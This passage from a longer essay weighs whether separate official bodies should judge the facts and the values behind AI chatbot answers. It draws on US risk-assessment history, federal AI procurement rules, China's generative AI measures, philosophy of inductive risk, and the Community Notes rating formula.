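The EPA tried a middle course. Its Carcinogen Assessment Group worked in a different office from the staff who wrote regulations, and was largely free of their daily pressures. Outside reviewers still objected to some of its methods, such as treating an increase in mouse liver tumours as sufficient evidence that a chemical causes cancer. The reviewers regarded this as a scientific question, but the EPA's staff thought that science couldn't settle it and that the agency had made a policy choice to err on the side of caution. Putting the scientists in a separate office did not resolve the disagreement.

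The committee built its main argument on disputes like this one. A risk assessment contains many judgments about how cautious to be when the data run out, and those judgments rest partly on policy. If a different institution does the assessment, it also takes over those judgments and "would then have to become politically accountable". The same would be true of a fact body for AI that sets an assertion threshold. The committee also had practical objections: separation makes it harder for regulators to ask assessors what an estimate means, causes delays, and may leave an agency without enough scientists to understand the advice it receives. The committee didn't observe that last problem in its cases, but thought it a real risk.

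It therefore urged agencies to "establish and maintain a clear conceptual distinction" between assessing risks and choosing how to manage them, but recommended no radical reorganisation. Frank Press, the Council's chairman, explained in the letter accompanying the report that the basic problem was incomplete data, and that moving the assessors to another organisation wouldn't provide the missing data.

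To hold agencies to the distinction, the committee wanted written guidelines on how to fill gaps in the evidence and, before each decision, a full written assessment that identified the judgments involved. Standing panels of independent scientists would review the assessments before the agency announced what it planned to do. A panel could also choose to review cases in which the agency had decided not to regulate. The agency could reject the panel's advice but would have to show that it had considered it.

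The evidence for this was fairly thin. The committee had no accepted way to score the quality of an assessment and acknowledged relying heavily on its members' experience. It found that no structure reliably produced better assessments than the others. That is a reason not to reorganise, but it does not prove that a single body is best. The European Union later did the opposite when it set up the European Food Safety Authority.

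Two of the Council's later reports developed this advice. *Understanding Risk* (1996) argued that officials, scientists and the people affected should decide together which questions an analysis must answer, and revisit them as results come in. *Science and Decisions* (2009) moved the policy options to the start of the process, so that assessors would compare specific options instead of describing a hazard in general. It kept the conceptual distinction between assessing and managing risk, and warned that risk managers' preferences must not improperly influence the assessment. Both reports strengthen the argument that analysts should gather the facts a decision requires. They also give people who want a particular decision an earlier chance to influence which facts are collected.

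### One buyer and two tests

The US government now has a single authority of this kind for the AI models it buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". That December the director of the Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which told agencies how to apply the order.

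Every language model an agency buys must meet two tests. *Truth-seeking* means the model answers factual questions truthfully, gives priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. *Ideological neutrality* means the model is a nonpartisan tool that doesn't slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The first test is mostly about facts and the second mostly about conduct, so the two questions stay distinct even though the purchasing agency judges both.

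Vought requires agencies to ask every vendor for four things: an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores (such as a "model card"), guidance for users, and a way for users to complain to the vendor about answers that fail either test. An agency can ask for more if the planned use calls for it, for example because the public will use the model. It might ask what the developer did in training to make answers more factual, what instructions the system prompt contains for handling contradictory evidence, which outputs the filters block, or how the model scored on tests of political bias. It can also ask about any changes the developer made to comply with another government's rules. Agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as the model's weights.

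Each agency also had to set up its own channel for staff to report answers that fail a test. If the agency agrees that a model doesn't comply and the vendor refuses to correct it, the agency can terminate the contract for default. The memorandum expires after two years, in December 2027, unless the director decides otherwise. National security systems are exempt, although Vought encourages agencies to apply the tests to them where feasible.

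M-26-04 has no procedure for settling disputed facts. Suppose a Labor Department employee reports that the department's chatbot understates the job losses from a higher minimum wage, and the vendor replies that the chatbot describes the research correctly. Vought doesn't specify who examines the studies, how sure that person has to be, or where the vendor can appeal the factual finding. Evans and colleagues would first settle what the statement meant and then ask whether a good system could have avoided the error. Vought mostly asks agencies to check how a developer builds and tests a model, not to rule on individual answers. That is sensible for routine purchases, but it leaves the difficult cases to whoever is running the contract.

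### How agencies have applied the tests

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) put the tests into a contract clause in May. A contractor must run government-approved bias tests, including pairs of prompts that differ only in political slant, and must check each year that the model still complies. If the government "reasonably determines" that the contractor has materially failed to comply, it can demand a correction plan. A contractor that misses the deadline may lose payments, get a bad performance record or lose the contract. The clause doesn't yet cover the contractors that manage and operate the department's sites, because the department found research harder to fit into the rules.

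The clause also shows how the two tests can conflict. By default, a model's answers may not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint", but a true statement often disadvantages a viewpoint. If strong evidence showed that a particular wage rise had eliminated very few jobs, a model that reported this would weaken the case of everyone who had predicted mass layoffs, so it would pass the truth test and arguably fail the neutrality test. A single authority can at least settle such conflicts quickly, though it can also settle them differently depending on whose viewpoint suffers.

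The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies use, had more trouble. Its first draft clause, published in March 2026, named "Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" as an example of a forbidden dogma. The executive order had used the same example (Harper 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*), but Vought had left it out. *GSA's New AI Clause*, an analysis by the law firm Baker Botts, pointed out that the draft offered no standard for distinguishing ideological content from a legitimate safety measure. If a company tested its model for demographic bias, as some state laws increasingly require, the government might treat the tests themselves as ideology.

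GSA revised the draft in June but kept the right to test models without warning. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, it would have to reveal its benchmarks only when it cited bias as grounds for acting against a contractor. More than 75 comments followed. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, quotes a trade coalition's objection that companies reselling or hosting someone else's model generally can't guarantee its neutrality. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and three other advocacy groups objected that "objectivity" and "historical accuracy" were undefined, so a government that also wrote the benchmarks could pressure developers to suit their models to one administration's politics (EPIC, 2026).

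The final version, which took effect on 19 October, is milder. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that GSA had dropped the ban on partisan judgments and now asks only for "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions accurately. But the government may still test for truthfulness, bias, "unsolicited ideological content" and "other factors determined by the Government", and may suspend a model at any time. The neutrality rule has largely gone from the contractor's written duties but is still part of the government's tests, so a contractor can no longer read in advance exactly what its model has to avoid.

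The next day, the Pentagon issued a memorandum that makes compliance mandatory but, as Harper describes it, gives each part of the department templates to adapt. Different offices could therefore judge the same model by somewhat different wording. Dozens of contracting officers may end up exercising what is formally a single authority, which weakens the claim that a single body makes responsibility clear.

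No agency appears to have terminated a contract because a model failed either test, and no court appears to have ruled on what the tests mean. The government's most prominent dispute with an AI vendor this year, its break with Anthropic, was about the limits Anthropic set on military uses of Claude, not whether Claude's answers were true or neutral. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) mentions that break as the background to GSA's first draft. The absence of disputes over the tests may mean that agencies are applying them lightly. It could also mean that vendors quietly adjust their models to keep a customer, which would leave courts nothing to review.

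### China's single regulator

China applies joint control to chatbots the public uses, not only to those the state buys. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which also polices online speech, leads enforcement of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and take effective steps to make generated text more accurate and reliable. An earlier draft required the text to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee, and the regulator relaxed that demand while keeping the political one. The measures also ban "false and harmful information" in the same clause as incitement to subvert the state, so a provider has little reason to ask whether an objection to an answer is factual or political. Often the safest course is for the model not to answer. The United States differs in two important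 ways, because its rules cover only government purchases and vendors can go to court. But the Chinese case shows that listing accuracy and values as separate duties doesn't protect accuracy if the same officials enforce both and care much more about values.

### Calling a value a fact

Imagine that a senior official dislikes what a government chatbot tells employers about the minimum wage. If the two powers belonged to separate bodies, he would have to persuade the fact body that the answer was wrong. Under M-26-04, he can call the answer either inaccurate or partisan, and both findings lead to the same demand for correction. He could also have the truth benchmark mark his own opinion, such as "higher minimum wages destroy jobs", as the correct answer. If the benchmark is secret, nobody outside the government would notice until the government used it against a vendor.

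Elections are supposed to deter this, and they are a reasonable check on value judgments but work less well on facts. Few voters will ever see the output a civil servant gets from a model, and an official who answers to the majority has a motive to endorse whatever the majority already believes. Accountability can therefore make a body worse at counting lost jobs, even though it gives the body the right to decide how much each one matters.

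The Red Book's safeguards address this more directly, and M-26-04 has almost none of them. It has no written rules for handling conflicting studies, no published finding that separates evidence from policy, and no independent panel to review such a finding. The government could add all of these without creating a separate body for facts. GSA's retreat after public comment suggests that outside criticism can change a single authority's decisions, at least when the rule is public and large vendors are among the critics.

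Politics could still influence written rules. OSHA adopted guidelines for identifying carcinogens in 1980, and the committee observed that they reflected the policy views of the officials then in charge. By the time the committee reported, new officials were planning changes that reflected their own views. But an administration can't rewrite a published guideline without its opponents being able to see the change, which is much better than a quiet change to a test suite.

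That leaves independent review as the most important safeguard. The reviewers would need to be hard for the authority to replace and free to choose which cases they examine. Such a panel would closely resemble a separate fact body, except that it could only advise. When the FDA asked a board of three independent scientists to review the safety of the sweetener aspartame, the board concluded that the agency shouldn't approve it. The commissioner rejected that conclusion and published his reasons, including what he thought the scientists had got wrong.

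## The case that facts and values cannot be cleanly divided

Two reviewers could read the same studies of aspartame, agree on every number, and still disagree about whether to call the sweetener safe, because one wants more proof. Neither has made a scientific mistake. Some philosophers of science think disagreements like this occur throughout factual work. If they are right, a fact body would make value judgments whenever it approved an uncertain claim, and so would the scientists inside a single body that kept separate records.

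### How sure is sure enough

Evidence never makes an empirical claim completely certain, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is good enough. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that how good the evidence must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. A company needs stronger evidence to state that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than to state that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim *inductive risk*, a term from Carl Hempel.

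Rudner's argument was about accepting and rejecting hypotheses, which is part of science itself. This set it apart from the familiar points that scientists have biases and that values influence which topics they study. Defenders of value-free science could answer those by saying that bias is a failing and that choosing a topic comes before the science starts.

Scientists often follow a convention instead of thinking about which mistakes matter more. In many fields they treat a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large no more than 5% of the time. Cranor (1993), in *Science Courts, Evidentiary Procedures and Mixed Science-Policy Decisions*, points out that such research standards mainly guard against false alarms, because a false finding can misdirect later research. A public health agency may worry more about missing a real danger. So a fact body that adopted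 the usual scientific standard would also be adopting a view about which mistakes matter more.

### Deriving the assertion threshold

Suppose a chatbot can either state a claim or withhold it, and the claim has probability *p* of being true. Stating a falsehood costs *a*, withholding a truth costs *b*, and the other two outcomes cost nothing. Then:

expected cost of stating = (1 − p) × a

expected cost of withholding = p × b

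Stating the claim is better when (1 − p) × a is less than p × b. Adding p × a to both sides gives a < p × (a + b), so the chatbot should state the claim only when

p > a / (a + b)

The right-hand side is the assertion threshold. Suppose the evidence gives a probability of 0.8 that a planned minimum-wage rise will eliminate jobs. If stating a falsehood and withholding a truth are equally bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 and the chatbot states the claim. If stating a falsehood is nine times as bad, the threshold is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9 and the chatbot withholds the claim, even though the evidence about jobs is the same. Stating it would now have an expected loss of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, compared with 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for withholding it.

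People would disagree about *a* and *b* along political lines. Someone who fears that a false warning would stop a rise that poor workers need might choose 9 and 1. Someone who fears that workers will lose their jobs without any warning might choose 1 and 9, which lowers the threshold to 0.1. Even if it summarised every study correctly, a fact body could also slant a model by using a high threshold for claims that help one party and a low one for claims that help the other. A uniform threshold would prevent that and be easy to audit, but it would treat a mistake about a lethal drug like a mistake about belt buckles.

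### Values inside the evidence

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that researchers take inductive risks while they are still choosing methods and classifying data. On this argument, a value body that chose only the threshold and left the evidence to the fact body would be involved too late.

Her main example is dioxin, a pollutant. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a two-year study of rats dosed with it, and regulators relied heavily on the results. Pathologists examined the same slides of female rats' livers three times, for the original study, for the EPA in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review couldn't agree, so they voted and treated four votes as a consensus. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that review.

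A pathologist who classes every doubtful growth as harmless will probably miss some cancers, and regulators may then allow too much dioxin. Classing them all as malignant may impose needless costs on industry. Hiding which rats received dioxin would normally help, since the pathologist's habit would then affect dosed and undosed animals alike. But the two higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, so the pathologists could recognise those slides, and most of the doubtful growths were on them.

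The next dispute was about whether a safe dose exists. Rats on the lowest dose didn't have significantly more tumours than undosed rats, which might mean that small amounts are harmless. But a study with 50 rats at each dose can't detect an increase of one percentage point, which would mean many cancers in a country of millions. Countries that assumed a safe dose allowed roughly 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that assumed no dose was safe, such as the United States. Larger studies would make both kinds of error less likely, but even a study with 200 rats cost about $3 million.

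A fact body that estimated job losses would face similar choices. Its evaluators would have to decide whether an ambiguous study found a small loss or no effect, and whether to include a study with a poor comparison group. Some philosophers say that the people who use the science should worry about the consequences of error. Douglas replies that those people never see most of the choices. In this case, they would see the 0.8 figure but not how the evaluators had handled the doubtful studies behind it.

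She sets clear limits on her argument. Values can affect how much proof to demand, but wanting a claim to be true is never evidence for it. Values also matter little where the chance of error is tiny, or where an error would affect nobody outside the field, as in some research on atom beams. The argument therefore applies mostly to questions that are both uncertain and consequential, as most contested questions are.

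### Reporting the probability instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. If a batch of polio vaccine is probably free of live virus, a doctor who wants to give it to children needs to be surer of this than a vet who wants to give it to pet monkeys. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe for both uses may well give one of them the wrong verdict. The scientist should instead give both the same probability and let each decide whether it is high enough.

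This suits a chatbot quite well. It could tell a café owner and a state senator that there is an 80% chance of job losses, and each could judge for themselves how serious it would be to be wrong in either direction.

Rudner had already answered this proposal. He argued that a scientist who settles on 0.8 is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.8. That hypothesis could also be wrong, so somebody still has to decide when the evidence for it is good enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists needn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either. But he called the objection one of the weightiest against his view, and thought the difficulties might prove fatal to it. He also admitted that real science looks nothing like his account, since physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations as laws, without giving their probability.

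Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, argues that scientists can keep value judgments out of their findings without giving exact probabilities. They can give a range, say only that something is possible, or make a claim conditional on an assumption. They can keep weakening the claim until it is about as certain as the claim that Africa is larger than Australia. He cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) guidance for authors, under which the form of a finding depends on how much they know. As Betz reads it, experts who can't agree on a range should give only an order of magnitude.

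Douglas had objected in a 2009 book that scientists must still judge whether their statement of uncertainty is accurate enough. Betz answers that they can always hedge further, if necessary by admitting complete ignorance, which carries little risk of being wrong. In a reply to Betz, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, the philosopher Stephen John argues that the IPCC hasn't escaped the problem because it still has to "translate" claims. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, also thinks that having to communicate results to policymakers forces advisers to make value judgments.

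Betz's bigger problem seems to be usefulness. Cranor suspects that if opposing scientists reported only what they agreed on about a possible carcinogen, they might report only the tumour counts in the animals, which would hardly help a regulator. Similarly, raising the minimum wage to $18 an hour would almost certainly eliminate between none and half of a state's jobs, but that range is too wide to be much use to a senator.

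Even so, much of Jeffrey's reply holds for a model that can state probabilities. Rudner is right that a stated probability of 0.8 could be wrong, but a small error in a probability usually does less harm than a wrong verdict. If the evidence supports 0.78, the error would change the actions only of users whose threshold lies between 0.78 and 0.8. A yes-or-no verdict imposes one threshold on everyone. Jeffrey mentioned that the scientist could instead make a separate decision for each use of a hypothesis. That would be a lot of work for a scientist, but a chatbot could ask what the user is trying to decide.

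The reply is weaker on the topics where people most want a neutral fact body. Reasonable choices about which minimum-wage studies to trust might produce anything from 0.6 to 0.9, and no later event will clearly show which choice was right. A user with a threshold of 0.75 would still be relying on the evaluators' judgment. The fact body should probably publish the whole range and the choices behind it.

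A chatbot also can't attach a probability to every sentence. It states most claims plainly or leaves them out, so it always applies some threshold, and models already differ much in how often they guess when they don't know an answer. In *Inductive risk and the contexts of communication* (2015), John argues that the argument from inductive risk doesn't apply to communication with the public, and that there are ethical reasons to keep values out of such communication. A chatbot talks to one person at a time but reaches millions, so it is not obvious whether its answers count as public communication in his sense. A published threshold that applies to whole classes of claims seems safer than one that a developer can adjust topic by topic. Choosing that threshold means judging which errors are worse, so the job belongs with the value body, and the fact body would lose one of its main powers.

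### Mixed claims

Probabilities don't help separate facts from values when the value judgment is part of a word's meaning. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that many ordinary terms describe and evaluate at the same time. Calling a teacher cruel describes how the teacher behaves and also condemns it, and Putnam doubted that anyone could cleanly separate the description from the condemnation.

Alexandrova's *Can the science of well-being be objective?* applies a similar idea to research findings. It defines a *mixed claim* as an empirical claim about a cause or correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgment. Such a claim remains mixed however strong the evidence for it is.

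Users often ask chatbots about such claims. Suppose a user asks whether a higher minimum wage would reduce poverty, and the increase would raise one family's income from $30,000 to $33,000. If the poverty line is $32,000, based on the cost of basic goods, the family escapes poverty. If the line is 60% of a median income of $70,000, or $42,000, the family is still poor. Both answers use the same income figures, but they differ on whether poverty means lacking necessities or falling too far behind everyone else.

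Another user might ask whether a better-paid job with a long commute would make her better off. Researchers have linked long commutes to lower well-being, but psychologists use at least three conceptions of well-being: a good balance of pleasant over unpleasant emotions, satisfaction with life as a whole, and good functioning, including competence and a sense of meaning. The new job might make her miserable in traffic every morning but more satisfied with her life. If a chatbot tells her only that long commutes reduce well-being, it has chosen one of these conceptions for her.

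The standard remedy, which Alexandrova traces to the philosopher Ernest Nagel, is to make the claim conditional. The chatbot could say that the rise would reduce poverty if poverty means an income below $32,000. Alexandrova objects that somebody still has to choose which definitions to use. The public disagrees about them, and listing them all is impossible, because some traditions define well-being as knowledge of God or as a meditative state.

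She also considers the proposal that scientists handle the facts while philosophers or democratic decision-makers choose the definitions, which is very close to having two bodies. She objects that value questions keep coming up during the research. Researchers measuring child well-being, for example, must distinguish healthy from unhealthy parental involvement. The scientists also learn things that improve their value judgments. Developmental psychologists treat attachment as crucial to a child's well-being partly because they know what growing up in an institution did to orphans. A value body that never dealt with the evidence would lack that knowledge.

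This is less damaging for a chatbot than it sounds. Poverty has a few widely used definitions, and a model can give the result for two of them in a couple of sentences. A value body could choose the definitions and a fact body could calculate the results. This would be much clumsier for well-being, because the two bodies would have to consult each other constantly, which NIOSH and OSHA did badly.

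Alexandrova worries about researchers who impose a definition people have good reason to reject, or who don't notice they have chosen one. She heard of a British Treasury economist who insisted that evaluation simply means cost-benefit analysis. Her rules are to make the value assumptions explicit, check whether they hold up across the relevant disagreements, and consult the people concerned. A single body could follow these rules as well as two could.

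### Questions that science can't answer

Other questions contain no disputed word, but evidence still can't settle them. In *Science and Trans-Science*, the nuclear physicist Weinberg (1972) called them *trans-scientific*, meaning that people can ask them of science but science can't answer them.

One of his examples is the effect of very low doses of radiation. In mice, a dose of 30 roentgens doubles the natural mutation rate. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, slightly less than the yearly exposure that American standards then allowed, would raise the rate by 0.5%. Testing that directly at 95% confidence would take about 8 billion mice, and even 60% confidence would take 195 million. Another example is a reactor accident with an estimated probability of one in ten million per reactor per year. At that rate, 1,000 reactors running for 10,000 years would have about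 one accident, so engineers instead work from the failure rates of the parts. But they can't prove they have thought of every way a reactor might fail.

Weinberg put much of social science in the same category because people vary so much, though he suggested economics as a possible exception. Economics may belong there too, since economists can't observe how a state's economy would have performed without its minimum-wage increase.

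Weinberg still thought scientists could settle some questions by their usual methods, and he wanted them to leave the rest to politics or to formal hearings with cross-examination. This is fairly close to the case for two bodies. But someone has to decide where the science stops, and Weinberg observed that this is often what is in dispute. In a bitter argument over low-level radiation, neither side would admit that the question was unanswerable.

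The line can also move. A letter to the journal, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, proposed distinguishing questions that science can never answer from those it can't answer yet. A fact body for AI would need that distinction, because better models may turn some unanswered questions into ordinary research problems.

In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the role of science in law and politics, examined how American regulators use scientific advice. She found that advisers and officials negotiate where science ends and policy begins, and that the arrangements that worked best politically tended to leave them room to do so. This is a problem for anyone who wants to write the division into a charter in advance. Separate AI bodies for facts and values would probably negotiate the boundary too, and the public might see only the agreed result, labelled as fact.

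### A science court with citizens as judges

The political scientist Zeynep Pamuk would hold that argument in public. She starts from Arthur Kantrowitz's proposal for a science court, in which scientists would judge factual disputes and leave values for later. Pamuk told Undark, in *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts*, that she dropped his division between facts and values because people can't debate the science separately from its use in policy. She also thought a court made up only of scientists was elitist.

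Her court would take a policy question with two clear sides, such as whether to have a strict or a looser lockdown. Scientists would argue for each side and question one another, which should expose weak evidence and hidden uncertainty. A jury of randomly selected citizens, who would bring their own political beliefs, would then choose one of the two policies. By contrast, the juries that Evans and colleagues suggested would only rule on statements.

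Pamuk thinks such a court would have helped with masks early in the Covid-19 pandemic. American officials said unanimously that masks didn't help, although scientists were debating the evidence. When the advice changed in April 2020, many people didn't trust it. Pamuk concedes that an open disagreement might also have reduced trust. She replies that people would at least see how far the disagreement extended, and that overstating a consensus does more damage when the consensus turns out to be wrong. She also accepts that jurors would need better scientific literacy than many citizens now have, though not a PhD.

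For AI, a jury might hear labour economists argue over whether chatbots should say that a large minimum-wage rise is likely to eliminate jobs, or present the range of estimates without a headline conclusion. The jury would settle the evidence, the threshold and the chatbot's conduct together, and ordinary citizens would make the value judgment openly. But chatbots answer questions on far more topics than any jury could hear, so most answers would still depend on staff who extended the verdicts to new cases. Whoever wrote the two options would also have a lot of power, because a jury that had to choose between "likely to eliminate jobs" and "a range of estimates" could not decide that the chatbot should say the losses would be small.

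## The case against any official arbiter of truth

When American officials were wrong about masks in early 2020, people who looked elsewhere could find doctors who disagreed. If a fact body had adopted the official advice, every chatbot under its authority would have repeated the mistake until the body changed its ruling. Opponents of any official arbiter think this danger outweighs any accuracy such a body would add the rest of the time.

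### Power, error and dissent

A fact body becomes more worth capturing as more models follow it. Whoever controlled it could influence every model's answers about jobs, crime or vaccines. Governments already pressure institutions that only produce statistics. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak employment figures. A body that also decided what chatbots may say about the minimum wage would be a more tempting target. Long terms and independent appointments would help, but a determined government will work harder to get around them as the body becomes more important.

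A shared arbiter also makes mistakes harder to notice. When two chatbots give different estimates of job losses, the user learns that the figure is uncertain. If both follow the same wrong ruling, their agreement looks like confirmation. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI already writes all or part of about 9% of newly published US news articles, and they worry that human review of AI work could dwindle. A certified error could then pass into articles, and from there into the training data for the next models.

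John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that anyone who silences an opinion assumes their own infallibility, and that even true beliefs turn into dogma if nobody contests them. Most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed in the 1980s that a bacterium causes many of them. A fact body that followed medical consensus before then would have had chatbots give researchers the wrong cause. Evans and colleagues would let a model raise such a hypothesis if it hedged or flagged its disagreement, which answers much of Mill's worry. But a developer that wants to keep its certificate may find it easier to train the model to avoid the subject.

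The free-speech objection is about who may punish falsehood. In 2012 the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals, partly because several justices feared giving the government a general power to police false statements. Evans and colleagues reply that a machine's freedom to state falsehoods matters less than a person's. That seems right, but users also lose something if they can't hear the best argument against the official view. The objection is strongest against a compulsory body that can impose penalties, and weaker against a voluntary certificate, which is more like a restaurant guide. But if a government buys only certified models, the certificate is no longer voluntary in practice.

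The obvious reply to these arguments is that each developer already decides what its models state. Opponents of an arbiter can answer that there are several developers and that users can switch between them. But there are only a few developers, so opponents also need to offer a better alternative.

### Several evaluators

Evans and colleagues considered having several evaluating bodies instead of one. Developers could opt in, and users could choose an evaluator they trusted. The evaluators would presumably agree on most questions, and users would learn from their disagreements. For example, a state senator who saw that three of four evaluators rejected an estimate of job losses would know more than a senator who saw a single certificate.

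If evaluators compete, each political camp might choose its own. Restaurant owners would prefer an evaluator that trusts the studies finding large job losses from minimum-wage increases, unions would prefer one that doesn't, and developers could sell a model to each. Most people don't agree with either camp about everything. Someone who sides with employers on wages and with environmentalists on climate would have to accept one camp's whole set of factual claims. Competition can also lower standards when the firm being assessed pays the assessor. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could take mortgage securities to whichever credit-rating agency was most generous, and many securities with top ratings later failed.

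Competition between evaluators works better on questions that are soon answered. Programmers find out quickly whether code runs, and a betting market on an election settles within months. Evaluators could publish their records on such questions, and users could abandon the inaccurate evaluators. Claims about the minimum wage can't be tested this way, so an evaluator might attract more customers by confirming what they already believe. Competing evaluators are still probably safer than one captured body, because a faction would have to capture each one separately and people could compare their rulings. But they wouldn't give the public a shared set of facts, which is much of what supporters of a fact body want.

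### Rules for reasoning instead of approved conclusions

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) proposes regulating how a model reasons but not what it concludes. Loi's *epistemic constitution* is a set of explicit rules for how an AI system weighs evidence, when it considers who is speaking, and how confident it sounds. He argues that models already follow unstated rules of this kind. Part of his evidence comes from his experiments, which found that a model can rate the same argument differently depending on its named source.

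Loi contrasts two ways to write such a constitution. A *Platonic* constitution assumes that somebody knows what correct reasoning is and can certify it. Auditors compare a model's answers with an approved standard, and by default it doesn't matter who made an argument. A *Liberal* constitution, in a sense unrelated to party politics, assumes that nobody is in that position. It protects the conditions under which people can challenge and correct each other. Two models could follow the same Liberal rules and reach different conclusions about the minimum wage, and Loi considers that appropriate. In his terms, a fact body that certifies models is mostly Platonic, although it becomes more Liberal if it keeps re-examining its rulings and lets models dispute them.

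Loi accepts the Platonic approach for claims that anyone can inspect directly, such as a mathematical proof. But he thinks most of what AI systems deal with is testimony. A chatbot can check the arithmetic in a minimum-wage study, but it has to take the payroll records on trust. Loi would have it assess the two parts separately and show the user which is which. The source can matter for the part that depends on trust. If a restaurant association admitted that the last minimum-wage rise had eliminated hardly any jobs, its admission would deserve more weight than the same statement from a union, because the association had something to lose. This holds only if the association really made the statement and lost something by making it. A more sophisticated Platonic code could include rules for such cases, but Loi thinks nobody could write them all in advance, because what people lose by contradicting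 their own side varies so much between groups and situations.

He adapts a test from the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon to decide which rules belong in the constitution. A model should form its beliefs by a policy that "could not be reasonably rejected" by others who want inquiry to stay robust, cooperative and self-correcting. The test depends on the complaint each person could make, not on the total benefit. For example, employers could reasonably reject a policy of discounting wage studies that employers paid for but not those that unions paid for. They would have much less to complain about if the model examined every funder's interest in the same way.

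Loi derives eight principles from the test. A model should make its reasons available, show where its claims come from, be as confident as the evidence warrants, and represent disagreements fairly. It should also answer challenges with reasons, revise its policies for good reasons but not under mere pressure, give credit to costly testimony, and keep its judgments stable when a user rewords the question.

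These principles have the advantage that a developer could adopt them without asking anyone which wage studies are right. They seem less able to settle a dispute, because employers and unions would each call the other side's complaints unreasonable, and somebody would have to rule on them. The test also counts only people who share the goal of sustaining good inquiry, so somebody must decide whether a lobby group qualifies. Even checking calibration requires someone to judge facts, because an auditor must decide which of the model's claims came true. Loi leaves open how developers would implement the rules and describes turning them into auditable standards as future work.

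He also cautions against dividing ethics from epistemology too sharply. In a footnote he calls his own contrast between ethical limits on outputs and rules for forming beliefs a simplification. Ethical commitments can shape how a system reasons, and epistemic rules also cover how it expresses its judgments. A rule on fair representation, for example, involves both. How much space a chatbot gives to economists who expect large job losses depends on the evidence, but it is also a decision about conduct. If separate fact and value bodies were writing a Liberal constitution, it would be hard to decide which of them should draft that rule.

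### How Community Notes works

Community Notes, on the social network X, is the closest thing to a large working system without an arbiter. Users write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other users rate the notes, with no editor ruling on whether they are true. According to X, a note appears publicly if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful.

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, described the method under the programme's original name. It predicts how each person will rate each note, on a scale where 0 means not helpful and 1 means helpful:

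predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The overall mean reflects how favourably people rate notes in general, and the rater term reflects how lenient one person is. The viewpoint factors place raters and notes on a single line, so their product is positive when rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The system finds the values that best reproduce all the past ratings, without any labels for who is on the left or the right, and people who rate alike end up close together. The note term is the part of a note's appeal that leniency and viewpoint don't explain.

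Suppose a post claims that a minimum-wage rise wiped out half the restaurant jobs in a state. One note calls the post employers' propaganda and cites a union. It has a note term of 0.15 and a viewpoint of −0.8, where negative means left. With an overall mean of 0.20, a rater term of 0.05 for everyone, and raters at −0.7 and 0.7, the predictions are:

left-leaning rater: 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.15 + (−0.7 × −0.8) = 0.96

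right-leaning rater: 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.15 + (0.7 × −0.8) = −0.16

Another note simply links to the official employment figures. Its note term is 0.45 and its viewpoint is −0.1:

left-leaning rater: 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.45 + (−0.7 × −0.1) = 0.77

right-leaning rater: 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.45 + (0.7 × −0.1) = 0.63

According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), a note is classed as helpful if its own term is at least 0.40, not helpful if it is −0.08 or below, and needing more ratings if it falls in between. So the note with the official figures can appear and the partisan one can't, although left-leaning raters prefer the partisan one. Even if those raters greatly outnumbered everyone else, the system would attribute most of their enthusiasm to their viewpoint.

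A note also needs enough ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that the main formula in effect adds about nine imaginary ratings of zero to every note:

note term = average unexplained appeal × number of ratings / (number of ratings + 9)

If the average is 0.5, ten ratings give a note term of 0.26, and the note needs 36 ratings to reach 0.40. This makes it harder for a few friends to get a note published, but it also holds back good notes that few people rate. X has other checks, including a limit on how partisan a note's viewpoint can be. Since late 2025, it has also used another model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

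### What the notes achieve

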